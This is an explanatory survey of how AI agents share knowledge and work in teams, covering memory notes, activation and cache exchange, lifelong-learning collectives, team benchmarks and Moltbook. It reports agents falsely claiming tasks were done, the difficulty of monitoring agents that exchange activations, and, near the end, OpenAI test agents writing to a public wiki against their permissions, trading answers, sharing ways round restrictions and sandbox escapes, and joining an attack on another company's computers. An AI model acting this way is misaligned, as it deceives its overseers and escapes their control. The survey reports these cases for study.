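The agents shared what they knew through Discord, a chat service. Four agents running on the model Kimi K2.5 used one server, and two running on Claude Opus used another. One of the study's eleven main cases covers how agents collaborate and share knowledge. Shapira and colleagues also found that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they hadn't. If an agent saves such a report in its memory and passes it on, other agents will receive a false claim that looks like a record of real experience.

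Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, and their handful of cases can show that these problems happen but not how often. The agents were also far from self-sufficient. People started most of the actions, and the agents often got stuck while setting up their own software. They rarely used the features that would have let them work unprompted, and some of those features were faulty.

Text has other limits that better software won't entirely remove. A search tool may miss a relevant note, especially if the note's author described the problem in different words. An instance has to process its notes again in every session, which uses computing power and takes up room in its context. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. A beginner won't play chess like a master, even with the master's written advice beside the board. Training could give a model that kind of skill, but that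 requires changing its weights.

### Passing internal states

When a model writes a message, most of what it has computed never appears in the text. The model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), while a layer that produces 4,000 16-bit numbers for that token outputs 64,000 bits. Many of those bits may be redundant, but agents that exchange activations can in principle share much more than the chosen words, such as information about alternatives the model did not choose.

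Models usually send their cache. As a language model reads, it stores some of the numbers from every layer for every token so that it doesn't have to process the text again. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for one model to pass its cache to another. The first model reads a question and builds its cache. A small network, trained for that pair of models, converts the cache into a form the second model can use and blends it with the second model's own. The second model then writes the answer. Fu and colleagues report that average accuracy was 8.5 to 10.5 percent higher than for the individual models and about 3 to 5 percent higher than when the models exchanged text. The method was also about twice as fast as exchanging text, because the first model didn't have to write anything.

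Zou, Yang and colleagues went further with LatentMAS, the method in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). While an agent reasons, the software repeatedly feeds the activations from the last layer back in as the next input, instead of turning them into tokens. It then passes the agent's whole cache to the next agent, and only the last agent writes an answer in words. LatentMAS needs no extra training. On nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, its accuracy was up to 14.6 percent higher than that of the methods Zou and colleagues compared it with. The agents produced 71 to 84 percent fewer tokens and finished about four times as fast.

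"Up to" refers to the best case, so the savings in tokens and time are better established than the gain in accuracy. The experiments in both papers used fairly small open models, and the largest commercial systems might gain more or less. The section on group performance discusses whether a problem should be given to several agents at all.

Compatibility is the main obstacle. Two models can encode the same idea in different activations, so a list of numbers that stands for "river bank" in one may stand for nothing in the other. LatentMAS avoids this by giving its agents the same underlying model, or at least models whose layers have the same shape. Cache-to-Cache can connect different models, but somebody has to train a translator for each pair and direction. Ten different models would need 90 translators (10 × 9) to exchange caches freely, but none to exchange text.

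Activations are also lost when the job ends unless somebody saves them, and a saved cache is bulky and becomes useless when the developer changes the weights. People also can't read activations directly. A supervisor who suspects that two agents have agreed to hide something can search their messages, but to interpret activations, at 64,000 bits per token, she needs other tools, which are still unreliable.

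### A collective of lifelong learners

Most of these methods either leave the weights unchanged or depend on a central server. Soltoggio and colleagues propose "shared experience lifelong learning", in which many separate agents keep updating their weights throughout their working lives and exchange what they learn. The agents would run on "edge" devices such as robots, phones and sensors, with knowledge spread across them rather than held on a central server.

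Each agent would need to combine what it learns with what it receives from others, use both to learn new tasks faster, request or send specific pieces of knowledge, and organise all this with the other agents without a central authority. Soltoggio and colleagues illustrate the idea with three imaginary agents. Agent 1 finishes one task and moves on to a second that agent 2 has already practised, so it begins at the level agent 2 had reached. For its third task, it receives a complete solution and doesn't need to practise.

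They suggest measuring the benefit either by how much more n agents achieve than one in a fixed time, or by how much sooner they reach a fixed level of performance. Because n agents use n times the equipment, sharing is worthwhile only if the speed-up is close to n or greater. The design could also limit the loss when some devices break, since the others would still hold most of the knowledge. And if one robot learned that a certain slope gives way, the others could avoid it without having to fall first.

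Loughborough University's press release *Top computer scientists say the future of artificial intelligence is similar to* compares the proposal to the Borg. Soltoggio's agents resemble the Borg only in sharing knowledge, since they keep their own objectives and independence. He expects the result to be "a democracy of AI agents" that reduces the risk of a few large systems dominating. The release also mentions that unethical or illicit knowledge could spread quickly. Independence may offer some protection, but an agent can keep its own goals and still accept a harmful skill from a neighbour.

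Parts of the design existed before the proposal. In *Multi-Agent Distributed Lifelong Learning for Collective Knowledge Acquisition* (2017), each agent builds up a store of general knowledge from its own series of tasks, compares it with its neighbours' stores and moves towards a local consensus. The agents don't have to reveal the specific models they trained. *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* (2023) uses parameter isolation, in which an agent leaves its main network unchanged and learns a separate "mask" for each task, a set of numbers that turns parts of the network up or down. Learning a new mask can't damage an old one, and a mask is easy to send to another agent that needs it. The paper's hypothesis is that n agents might learn a series of tasks up to n times faster than one. But a mask is of little use to an agent with a different main network,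 so this system also needs a common base.

Later work has developed individual parts further. Tarale et al. (2025), in *Distributed Multi-Agent Lifelong Learning*, built a system in which agents store some of what they have learned and train on it alongside new information, to prevent forgetting. Compared with their earlier rule for updating that memory, a new rule raised performance by 44 percent on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 categories, and by 27 percent on another image collection. They also found that an agent in their system can outperform one that learns alone and receives correct answers from its environment. *CollectiveFL* lets devices exchange knowledge without a remote server. Each device learns from several neighbours whose decisions follow a similar logic, which reduces the influence of any one biased neighbour. Its designers tested it on 13 public datasets.

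This is useful engineering, but sorting small pictures is far from a society of robots that teach one another skills. Practical systems haven't made much progress in that direction either. The CollEdge project intends to build decentralised learning of this kind. According to its entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, most current edge systems still send their updated models to a central server. Soltoggio predicted in the Loughborough release that today's large, expensive models, which can neither share nor keep learning, would not survive once such collectives emerged. By late 2026, the most capable systems were still large models that a few companies trained centrally.

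### What deployed systems do in late 2026

The AI systems people use still mostly don't learn from one another as they work, because developers freeze the weights after training. To add to what a model knows, a developer trains a new version and releases the new weights to everyone at once. Genewein and colleagues (2026) count continual learning among the capabilities researchers are still trying to add, and report fairly broad agreement that the current approach won't reach human-level AGI without such additions.

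Users can easily think that a chatbot's model learns from their conversations. A chatbot may remember someone's allergy from three months ago, but only because software saved a note and put it back into the context. The physicist in OhmyNews makes this point against Hinton, and on this point he is right. Some people count such notes as "continual learning". In the stricter sense, the term means that experience changes the model's weights, which for deployed language models generally happens between releases.

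What instances learn can still reach the weights, but more slowly. If its agreements with customers allow it, a company can save records of what its instances did, select the useful parts and use them to train the next version. Genewein and colleagues also imagine a faster form, in which a developer replays many lifetimes' worth of experience to produce a specialist and then starts as many copies of it as customers need. In both cases, other instances gain the knowledge only after a training run.

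For narrow products, that delay can be short. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes a model from the code editor company Cursor that suggests the next change a programmer might want to make. Cursor records which suggestions people accept, trains the model on the results and releases new versions several times a day. One new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28 percent more often. This is fairly close to Hinton's picture, in which many copies gather experience that updates one set of weights. But the task is small, and users provide a clear signal within seconds by accepting or ignoring each suggestion.

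An agent that spends a week on a legal case provides no such signal. The outcome may take months to arrive, and it may be unclear which of the agent's many decisions led to it. Clients may not allow their documents to shape a model that their opponents also use. Dishonest users could try to teach the model falsehoods, as they did in 2016 with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from people on Twitter and was posting racist messages within a day. Developers also test a model for dangerous behaviour before releasing it, and if its weights changed every hour, the model in use would always differ slightly from the one that passed the tests.

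## When many agents do better than one

Agents whose weights never change can still work together, and some commercial products already use teams of them. A team clearly gets more work done than one agent, but it is much less clear that its results are better.

In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) review research on groups of people, AI agents or both. They define collective intelligence as a group's ability to solve a broad range of problems and keep performing well as its surroundings change. A group could meet that definition and still do worse than its best member. The claim that machines together outperform any one of them needs a stricter test, under which a group shows collective intelligence on a task only if it does better than its best member working alone. The next section takes up the same question for networks that nobody planned,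 for which researchers have devised the Superminds Test.

Beating the average member would prove very little about a group. If five people guess the length of a river, the error of their average guess can't be larger than the average of their five errors. The group therefore does at least as well as its average member, even if nobody in it knows anything about rivers.

When the members are copies of one model, the best member is just one instance, and the difficulty is deciding how much computing to allow it. Ten copies can use ten times as much as one, but a customer who can afford ten could instead let one agent work ten times as long, or run ten agents separately and keep the best answer. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an unusually careful experiment that compares a team with both alternatives. The team's agents share a message board, recruit other agents and delegate work to them. In the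 first control, a single agent has to keep reasoning until it has used as many tokens as the team. In the second, eight agents work without communicating, then the same model reads their answers and submits one. A team that beats both controls has gained something from coordination itself.

### How groups gain and lose

Dividing the work saves time and avoids the limit on how much text one agent can hold in context. An agent reading 40 annual reports may run out of context after ten, whereas four agents can read ten each and exchange summaries. Specialisation helps if the agents differ usefully, which copies do only if they get separate training or different instructions, tools or documents. Cross-checking works well where a mistake is easier to spot than to avoid, as with a sum or a computer program that comes with tests.

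Repeated attempts are the simplest source of gain. *MolmoWeb* (2026) measured it for two small models that operate a web browser. Its designers ran each model five times on every task, with a language model judging which runs had succeeded. From these runs they estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of m runs succeeded, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

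where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A task with one success in five runs has a pass@4 of 80 percent, because only one of the five possible sets of four runs misses the success. Allowing four attempts raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points. That took four times as much computing, and the result is only as reliable as the judge, but it required no teamwork at all.

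The main drawback of working as a team is the need to communicate. A single agent has everything it has read and done in one context. Agents in a team each see only part of the job and must compress it into messages, which may omit a detail that another agent later needs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call this loss a "coordination tax". It grows quickly if every agent communicates with every other, since n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten agents and 4,950 for a hundred.

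Fred Brooks described the same problem among human programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), where he warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested the effect of team size on agents that build web applications. Each agent used fewer tokens as teams grew to about eight members, then more as they grew further, while the team's total kept rising. This finding is about token use, so it doesn't show which team size produced the best software.

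Agents can also pass on mistakes, since an agent that works from another's summary inherits any misreading in it. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6 percent of four-hour tasks.

Checking the work improves those odds. Suppose a reliable checker inspects the work after each hour and allows one retry. Each hour then has a 75 percent chance of success, and the four-hour job has a 32 percent chance (0.75⁴). This takes at most twice the original computing, plus whatever the checks use. Real agents don't follow this constant-risk model exactly. Ord later pointed to work by Gus Hamilton showing that agents do better on long tasks, and worse on short ones, than the model predicts.

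Some steps also have to wait for others. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that such steps limit how much extra processors can speed up a job, and the same reasoning applies to agents. Let p be the fraction of the job that n agents can share equally, with the rest open to only one agent at a time. Amdahl's law is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If one agent needs ten hours to write a market report, eight for reading and two for planning and writing, and only the reading can be shared, then p is 0.8. Four agents finish in four hours, eight agents in three, and a hundred agents in just under two hours and five minutes. Planning and writing still take two hours however many agents there are, so the speed-up never exceeds five. The same law, with p at 0.9, gives the tenfold limit that human review of code imposed in an earlier example.

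Amdahl's law assumes that communication takes no time. If the lead agent must also spend six minutes briefing each helper and reading its results, the job takes 2 + 8/n + 0.1n hours. The fastest team then has nine agents and takes about 3.8 hours. Twenty agents take 4.4 hours, and eighty take slightly longer than one agent working alone. Research teams suffer a related loss, the parallel penalty, which a later section covers.

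### Why a thousand copies can count as three

When a group pools its judgments, copies of one model help much less than their number suggests. Suppose a company asks n copies of a model to estimate the cost of a bridge and averages their answers. The error in each estimate has variance σ², which measures how widely the errors spread. Part of the error is common to every copy, because they all have the same mistaken idea of what steel costs. The rest varies at random from copy to copy.

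Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, which in this example is also the share of the variance that comes from the common part. Averaging divides the variance of the individual part by n but has no effect on the common part:

variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

If k estimators made completely independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/k. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for k gives the effective number of independent opinions:

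k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand agents count as about 3.3 independent ones, and the first ten count as 2.7. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the past decade continued for another, the effective computing power available for AI would grow ten-billion-fold. A company that used all of it to run more copies of its bridge estimator would still have the equivalent of about 3.3 independent estimates.

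This formula applies when agents pool their judgments, not when they divide up the work. If a thousand copies each translate a different file, the company gets a thousand translated files, even if they contain similar mistakes.

The arithmetic is different for repeated attempts, because only one has to succeed. As in the earlier example of a hundred attempts at a proof, they help only on problems the model has some chance of solving. You can't tell which problems those are from its score on a single attempt, because a model that solves 1 percent of a set may have a small chance on all of them or no chance on the other 99 percent.

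Conversation can make agents' answers more correlated. Hemmatian and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw one another's estimates converged on a narrower range of answers, made larger errors as a group and became overconfident. In mathematical models of networks, connected agents reliably reach a consensus, but it is close to the truth only if no small group of members has too much influence. An organiser who wants many opinions should therefore collect them before the agents start talking. The review also cites a study of networks that grew denser over time, so that members explored alone first and pooled their findings later. These networks did better than networks with any fixed pattern of connections.

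### What engineered teams have achieved

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial research feature that divides work among several agents. A lead agent reads the user's question, plans the work and saves the plan, because its context loses material once it exceeds 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, typically three to five, each with its own context and part of the question. They search the web at the same time and send back what they find. The lead agent combines the results and starts more subagents if it finds gaps. Finally, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

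On Anthropic's own test, a team made up of Claude Opus 4 leading smaller Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 working alone. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American firms. The team found the answer by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched them slowly, one after another, and failed.

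By the strict definition, that is collective intelligence on those tasks, since Opus 4 was presumably the strongest member. But the team might not do better than a single agent with equal computing, and Anthropic doesn't report a result for a single agent given the same number of tokens. In Anthropic's experience, agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and teams about fifteen times as many, so a typical team uses nearly four times as many as a typical agent. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80 percent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens.

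But a single agent can't always use that many tokens well. Its context is limited, so it starts losing its early findings, while each subagent begins with an empty context. This gives the team an advantage, though longer contexts would reduce it. A better model may also help more than extra tokens. Anthropic found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 brought a larger gain than doubling the older model's token budget.

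In early versions of Anthropic's system, lead agents started 50 subagents for simple questions, and subagents distracted one another with constant updates. When a lead agent gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then added rules to the lead agent's instructions, such as using one agent to find a simple fact and more than ten for complex research. It also warned that most programming tasks have fewer parts that agents can work on in parallel than research does.

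Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, ran a much broader comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns and reviews the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a leader but also lets members talk directly. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts, and the single agent could take as many steps as a whole team combined.

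| Test | Kind of task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Junior financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across web pages | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| WorkBench | Common office jobs | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
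| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

These are success rates averaged over the models. With budgets roughly matched, the relative effect of using a team ranged from a loss of 70 percent to a gain of 80.8 percent, with an average of −0.3 percent.

Records of the agents' work suggest why. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the leader could then combine their findings. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a short chain of steps. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the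 crafting was real work, and the messages between them used up steps that the task needed.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could succeed on about 45 percent of the tasks, though on WorkBench, where a single agent succeeded on 63 percent, the best team still did slightly better. Their statistical model explains about 37 percent of the variation in results it hadn't been fitted to, but it correctly identified the best arrangement in 87 percent of the cases held back for testing, compared with 20 percent for a random choice.

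Measured by failed tasks, their teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. They also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times, a difference they attribute to a leader's ability to catch mistakes. These larger figures are estimates, from token records, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Error amplification also had no significant effect on performance once the statistical model accounted for other features of the team.

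The independent teams were at a disadvantage too. The program that joined their outputs didn't compare the answers, hold a vote or choose the best one, so their poor results aren't evidence against repeated attempts with a good judge. Teams had at most four agents, so the results don't show how teams of hundreds would perform. On two of the tests, each arrangement attempted only 20 tasks.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues catalogued 14 ways that teams of agents fail. Some failures come from the specification, as when an agent ignores its assigned role or doesn't recognise that the job is finished. Others are misalignments between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring what another agent reported. The rest are failures of verification, in which the result isn't checked or the check misses the mistake. Kim and colleagues, who used these categories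 in their own analysis, note that the people classifying the failures agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The catalogue doesn't compare teams with lone agents, so it doesn't show whether teams fail more often.

Debate between agents also looks weaker in a fair comparison. Smit and others, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that it doesn't reliably beat self-consistency, in which one model answers a question several times and a program takes the most common answer. A single model can even stage a debate within its own reasoning, as a later section describes.

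Results from 2026 still depended on the task and the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) had models write programs and prove them correct. With Gemini 3, splitting each problem into smaller goals for several agents clearly beat using a single agent, but with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models, the single agent did better. Single agents made especially good use of small budgets, while in a few examples the team kept improving larger programs over hundreds of calls to the model.

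### From eight agents to ten thousand

Much larger teams are recent. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematics problem in a few days, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, says the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue goals together. Most of the older experiments imposed a structure on general-purpose models, so they may understate what agents trained for teamwork can do. Measuring how much teamwork contributed to the mathematical result, however, would require a comparison with 10,000 agents working without communicating.

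Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with 100 agents in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They used a model with 27 billion weights on tasks where a program could score every attempt. They tried 100 separate agents, one team of 100, and ten teams of ten, keeping the best result in each case. The ten small teams beat the separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. The researchers tried the single large team on four tasks, and the ten small teams beat it on all four.

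Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a lone agent scores 40 on average, a team of ten scores 55 and a team of a hundred scores 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 tries is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of ten is about 1.5 above. A hundred lone agents get many tries but start low, so their best score is about 65. The single large team starts higher but gets only one try, so its expected score is 60. The best of the ten small teams scores about 70.

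This is some of the better evidence for collective intelligence in machines, because it compared teams with the same number of agents working separately. The small teams also beat a leading commercial model on half the tasks for the same money, though on the other half the single stronger model did as well or better. The method needs a program that can score each attempt, which is available for formal proofs in mathematics but not for legal strategies or historians' theories.

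Several attempts to extrapolate from small teams to huge ones rest on little data. To test whether a fixed amount of hardware is better used for more agents or more time, *AIRA_2* (2026) gave AI research tasks to teams of one, two, four and eight subagents for up to 72 hours and fitted a curve to their performance. The curve has diminishing returns and approaches a perfect score as either the number of agents or the time increases without limit. But the researchers chose a formula with those properties before fitting it, so while the curve can help plan a team of six, it is no evidence about a team of a million.

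The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running more agents in parallel mostly gets work done faster. He finds that on harder problems the gains from adding agents often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, and that they are far smaller than forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume. He acknowledges that experimental data are scarcer than he would like and that better ways of dividing problems could change his conclusions. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, wasn't sure how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving steadily.

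Ord has raised a related concern that the cost of having agents do longer tasks may be rising even faster than the length of the tasks. *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* makes the general point that every way of using more computing on AI requires exponentially growing inputs for steady gains. If extra agents follow that pattern and each tenfold increase adds five points to a score, a group of 10 agents needs 90 more to gain the first five points and another 900 to gain the next five. A company might gladly pay for that many agents to produce one important proof, but not to do a payroll repair.

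### How alike different models are

Copies of the same AI system all have the same gaps in their knowledge. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that groups of AI agents with diverse ways of thinking are more likely to make deep intellectual breakthroughs than a single superintelligent agent. They draw on formal results and on research into human organisations and science.

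Hemmatian and colleagues describe some of the same research, in which groups whose members approach problems differently can outperform groups of stronger but more similar individuals. The benefit depends on the problem. If each small improvement leads towards the best answer, a closely connected group does best, because everyone can copy the best answer found so far. If there are many tempting but mediocre answers, a loosely connected group does better, because its members keep exploring for longer. Past a certain point, more diversity causes friction without producing more solutions.

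A developer could try to build a diverse team from different companies' models. This works only if the models differ, and Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argued that they are converging. The title refers to similar answers and doesn't imply that the models share memory or goals. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the argument in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* In the original paper's best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers reportedly fell into only two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

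Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and added eleven subjects, such as love, silence and the Internet. Several methods of grouping the answers all found more than two clusters. Yet 80.5 percent of the new answers about time compared it to a river, as did 90.2 percent of an older set supplied by Jiang's team. Only 3.3 percent of the older set used a weaving comparison. Time drew some of the least diverse answers of the twelve subjects, so it was a favourable example for the original claim. The critics accept that the answers are concentrated but dispute that they form two groups. They describe one dominant comparison and many rare ones.

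That correction is only slightly encouraging for anyone who wants a team with varied ideas. Much of the tail came from five models that often replied with several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the variety was equivalent to fewer than two equally common metaphors.

The critique is stronger on measurement. Jiang and colleagues treated two answers as convergent if they scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of text similarity, and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. But answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of same-prompt pairs expressing different ideas still passed the 0.8 threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some effect remains. Nobody had collected human answers for comparison, and eighty people in a hundred might also compare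 time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind effect is real.

Comparing metaphors can't show whether models make the same mistakes, because a metaphor isn't right or wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and others, looked at mistakes directly, using more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Errors were more closely correlated between models from the same company or with the same design. The larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their makers and designs differed.

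That 60 percent suggests that three leading models from three companies are worth fewer than three independent opinions, but it isn't a value of ρ and can't go straight into the formula for pooled opinions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. A team that relies on one model to check another may therefore miss the mistakes that both would make.

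Developers can try to restore diversity by varying the prompts, the tools or the training. Jiang and colleagues doubted that anything less than a change in training would be enough, partly because min-p, a method of picking tokens that is supposed to increase variety, left most of the similarity in place. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this probably shows only that min-p doesn't work. They report that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity of the answers. The rare metaphors already appeared under the ordinary prompt, so a different prompt could plausibly bring them out more often.

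Their test measured how different the texts were, not whether a varied team makes fewer mistakes. Hemmatian and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which groups of language-model agents performed better when their values were more diverse, although extreme diversity made the groups unstable. Giving agents different tools might reduce factual errors more than giving them different prompts. If one bridge estimator looks up current steel prices and another uses recent contracts, neither has to rely on the outdated price in the weights. If such measures lowered the correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 and each agent stayed as accurate as before, the most that a group of any size could be worth would rise from 3.3 independent opinions to 10.

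## What agents have done when they could communicate freely

A human designer gave each of the teams described so far a common task and a way to exchange messages. In 2026, researchers could also study large groups of agents that nobody had organised. Agents on one website could talk to one another freely but hardly did. OpenAI meant the agents in its tests to work alone, but they found places to leave messages, and in July hundreds of them together attacked another company's computers.

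### Two million agents, few conversations

In January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to read. The agents run on OpenClaw, the program Shapira and colleagues used, which has them browse, post and reply in a loop. The site attracted wide attention because some agents appeared to be founding a religion or proposing a language people couldn't read.

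It was hard to tell how much of this the agents had come up with themselves. Every agent has an owner, who writes its instructions and can tell it what to post. The security company Wiz reported in February that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents then registered on Moltbook, and that the site had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI. A striking post may therefore be a person's joke, and the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of independent participants.

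In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided having to interpret such posts by giving the agents on Moltbook tasks with known answers. They posted the tasks through "probing agents", accounts that looked and wrote like ordinary ones and did not steer the discussion afterwards. By then the site had more than two million agents. To count as collectively intelligent, the group had to outperform its best member.

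The hardest task used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems in many subjects. The second task used school arithmetic problems, with the facts needed to solve each one scattered over several comments. For example, one comment might give the number of basketball games a girl plays each year and another her points per game. In the third task, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one.

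| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct comment on 4 questions |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 comments correct |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments continued the count |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the models that most often power OpenClaw agents, also each answered the expert questions alone. They got 7.0 and 15.7 percent right, compared with 0.19 percent for Moltbook. Li and colleagues then had another model judge each Moltbook thread as a whole, giving credit for partial contributions that added up to an answer. Moltbook's score fell to 0.14 percent, or three questions.

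Most of this gap comes from questions that received no comments. On the 35 questions that did, Moltbook scored 11.4 percent by the first measure and 8.6 percent by the second, while the two models scored 14.3 and 20.0 percent. These differences amount to one to four questions. The group still did not beat its best member, which would probably have scored higher with extended reasoning, which Li and colleagues had switched off for both models.

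A discussion can be useful without reaching the answer, so Li and colleagues removed the comments that gave explicit answers and showed the rest to nine models. Three models did better than they had without the comments, one did the same and five did worse. Even the improvements may be due to chance. GPT-5.2 rose from 8.6 to 14.3 percent, but it had already scored 14.3 percent on the same 35 questions without discussion in the earlier comparison. About three-quarters of the comments were irrelevant or superficial, such as praise for an interesting question.

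Eleven of the twelve comments that attempted the arithmetic combined the scattered facts correctly, which suggests that the agents could do more than they did. Li and colleagues conclude that the main limit is participation. They also found that threads on ordinary posts rarely went beyond one round of replies. More popular posts attracted more agents, nearly ten on average for the most popular, but the exchanges were hardly any longer. This supports their view that conversation on Moltbook is shallow, though it doesn't show that ordinary posts go unanswered as often as the exam questions did.

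Nothing on Moltbook rewards an agent for solving a stranger's exam question. The test shows that having a huge number of agents that can communicate freely isn't enough for collective intelligence, but not what the same agents would do if they badly needed one another's help.

### Answers on a German wiki

Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were trading answers on a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). In *Import AI 472*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes researchers who think the test involved looking things up on the web, with permission to read pages but not to write on them. The agents still wrote on DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that Fortune (2026) calls largely dormant.

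Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, told Reuters that they found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised behaviour by agents. The agents first tried to edit the wiki on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, according to the technology site tbreak's account of their report. Activity rose sharply in June, when the agents began to address one another. They asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways to avoid their restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names.

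In this kind of exchange, an agent can copy one answer from a page and leave another without a plan, a leader or any knowledge of whether the other agents are still running. The evidence is limited because outside researchers could read the posts but not the instructions or reasoning behind them. They had to infer what the test was, and Ars Technica describes it as probably a test of hacking ability. OpenAI has acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident" and told Reuters that it was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. Activity on the wiki fell steeply a day after the company found out. By 10 September, Axios was reporting that volunteers kept finding other sites where agents had gathered.

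### The message board of July

Much better records exist for the July case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include the agents' reasoning, which is the text a model writes to itself before it acts. Statements about what an agent believed or wanted are based on that text.

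OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

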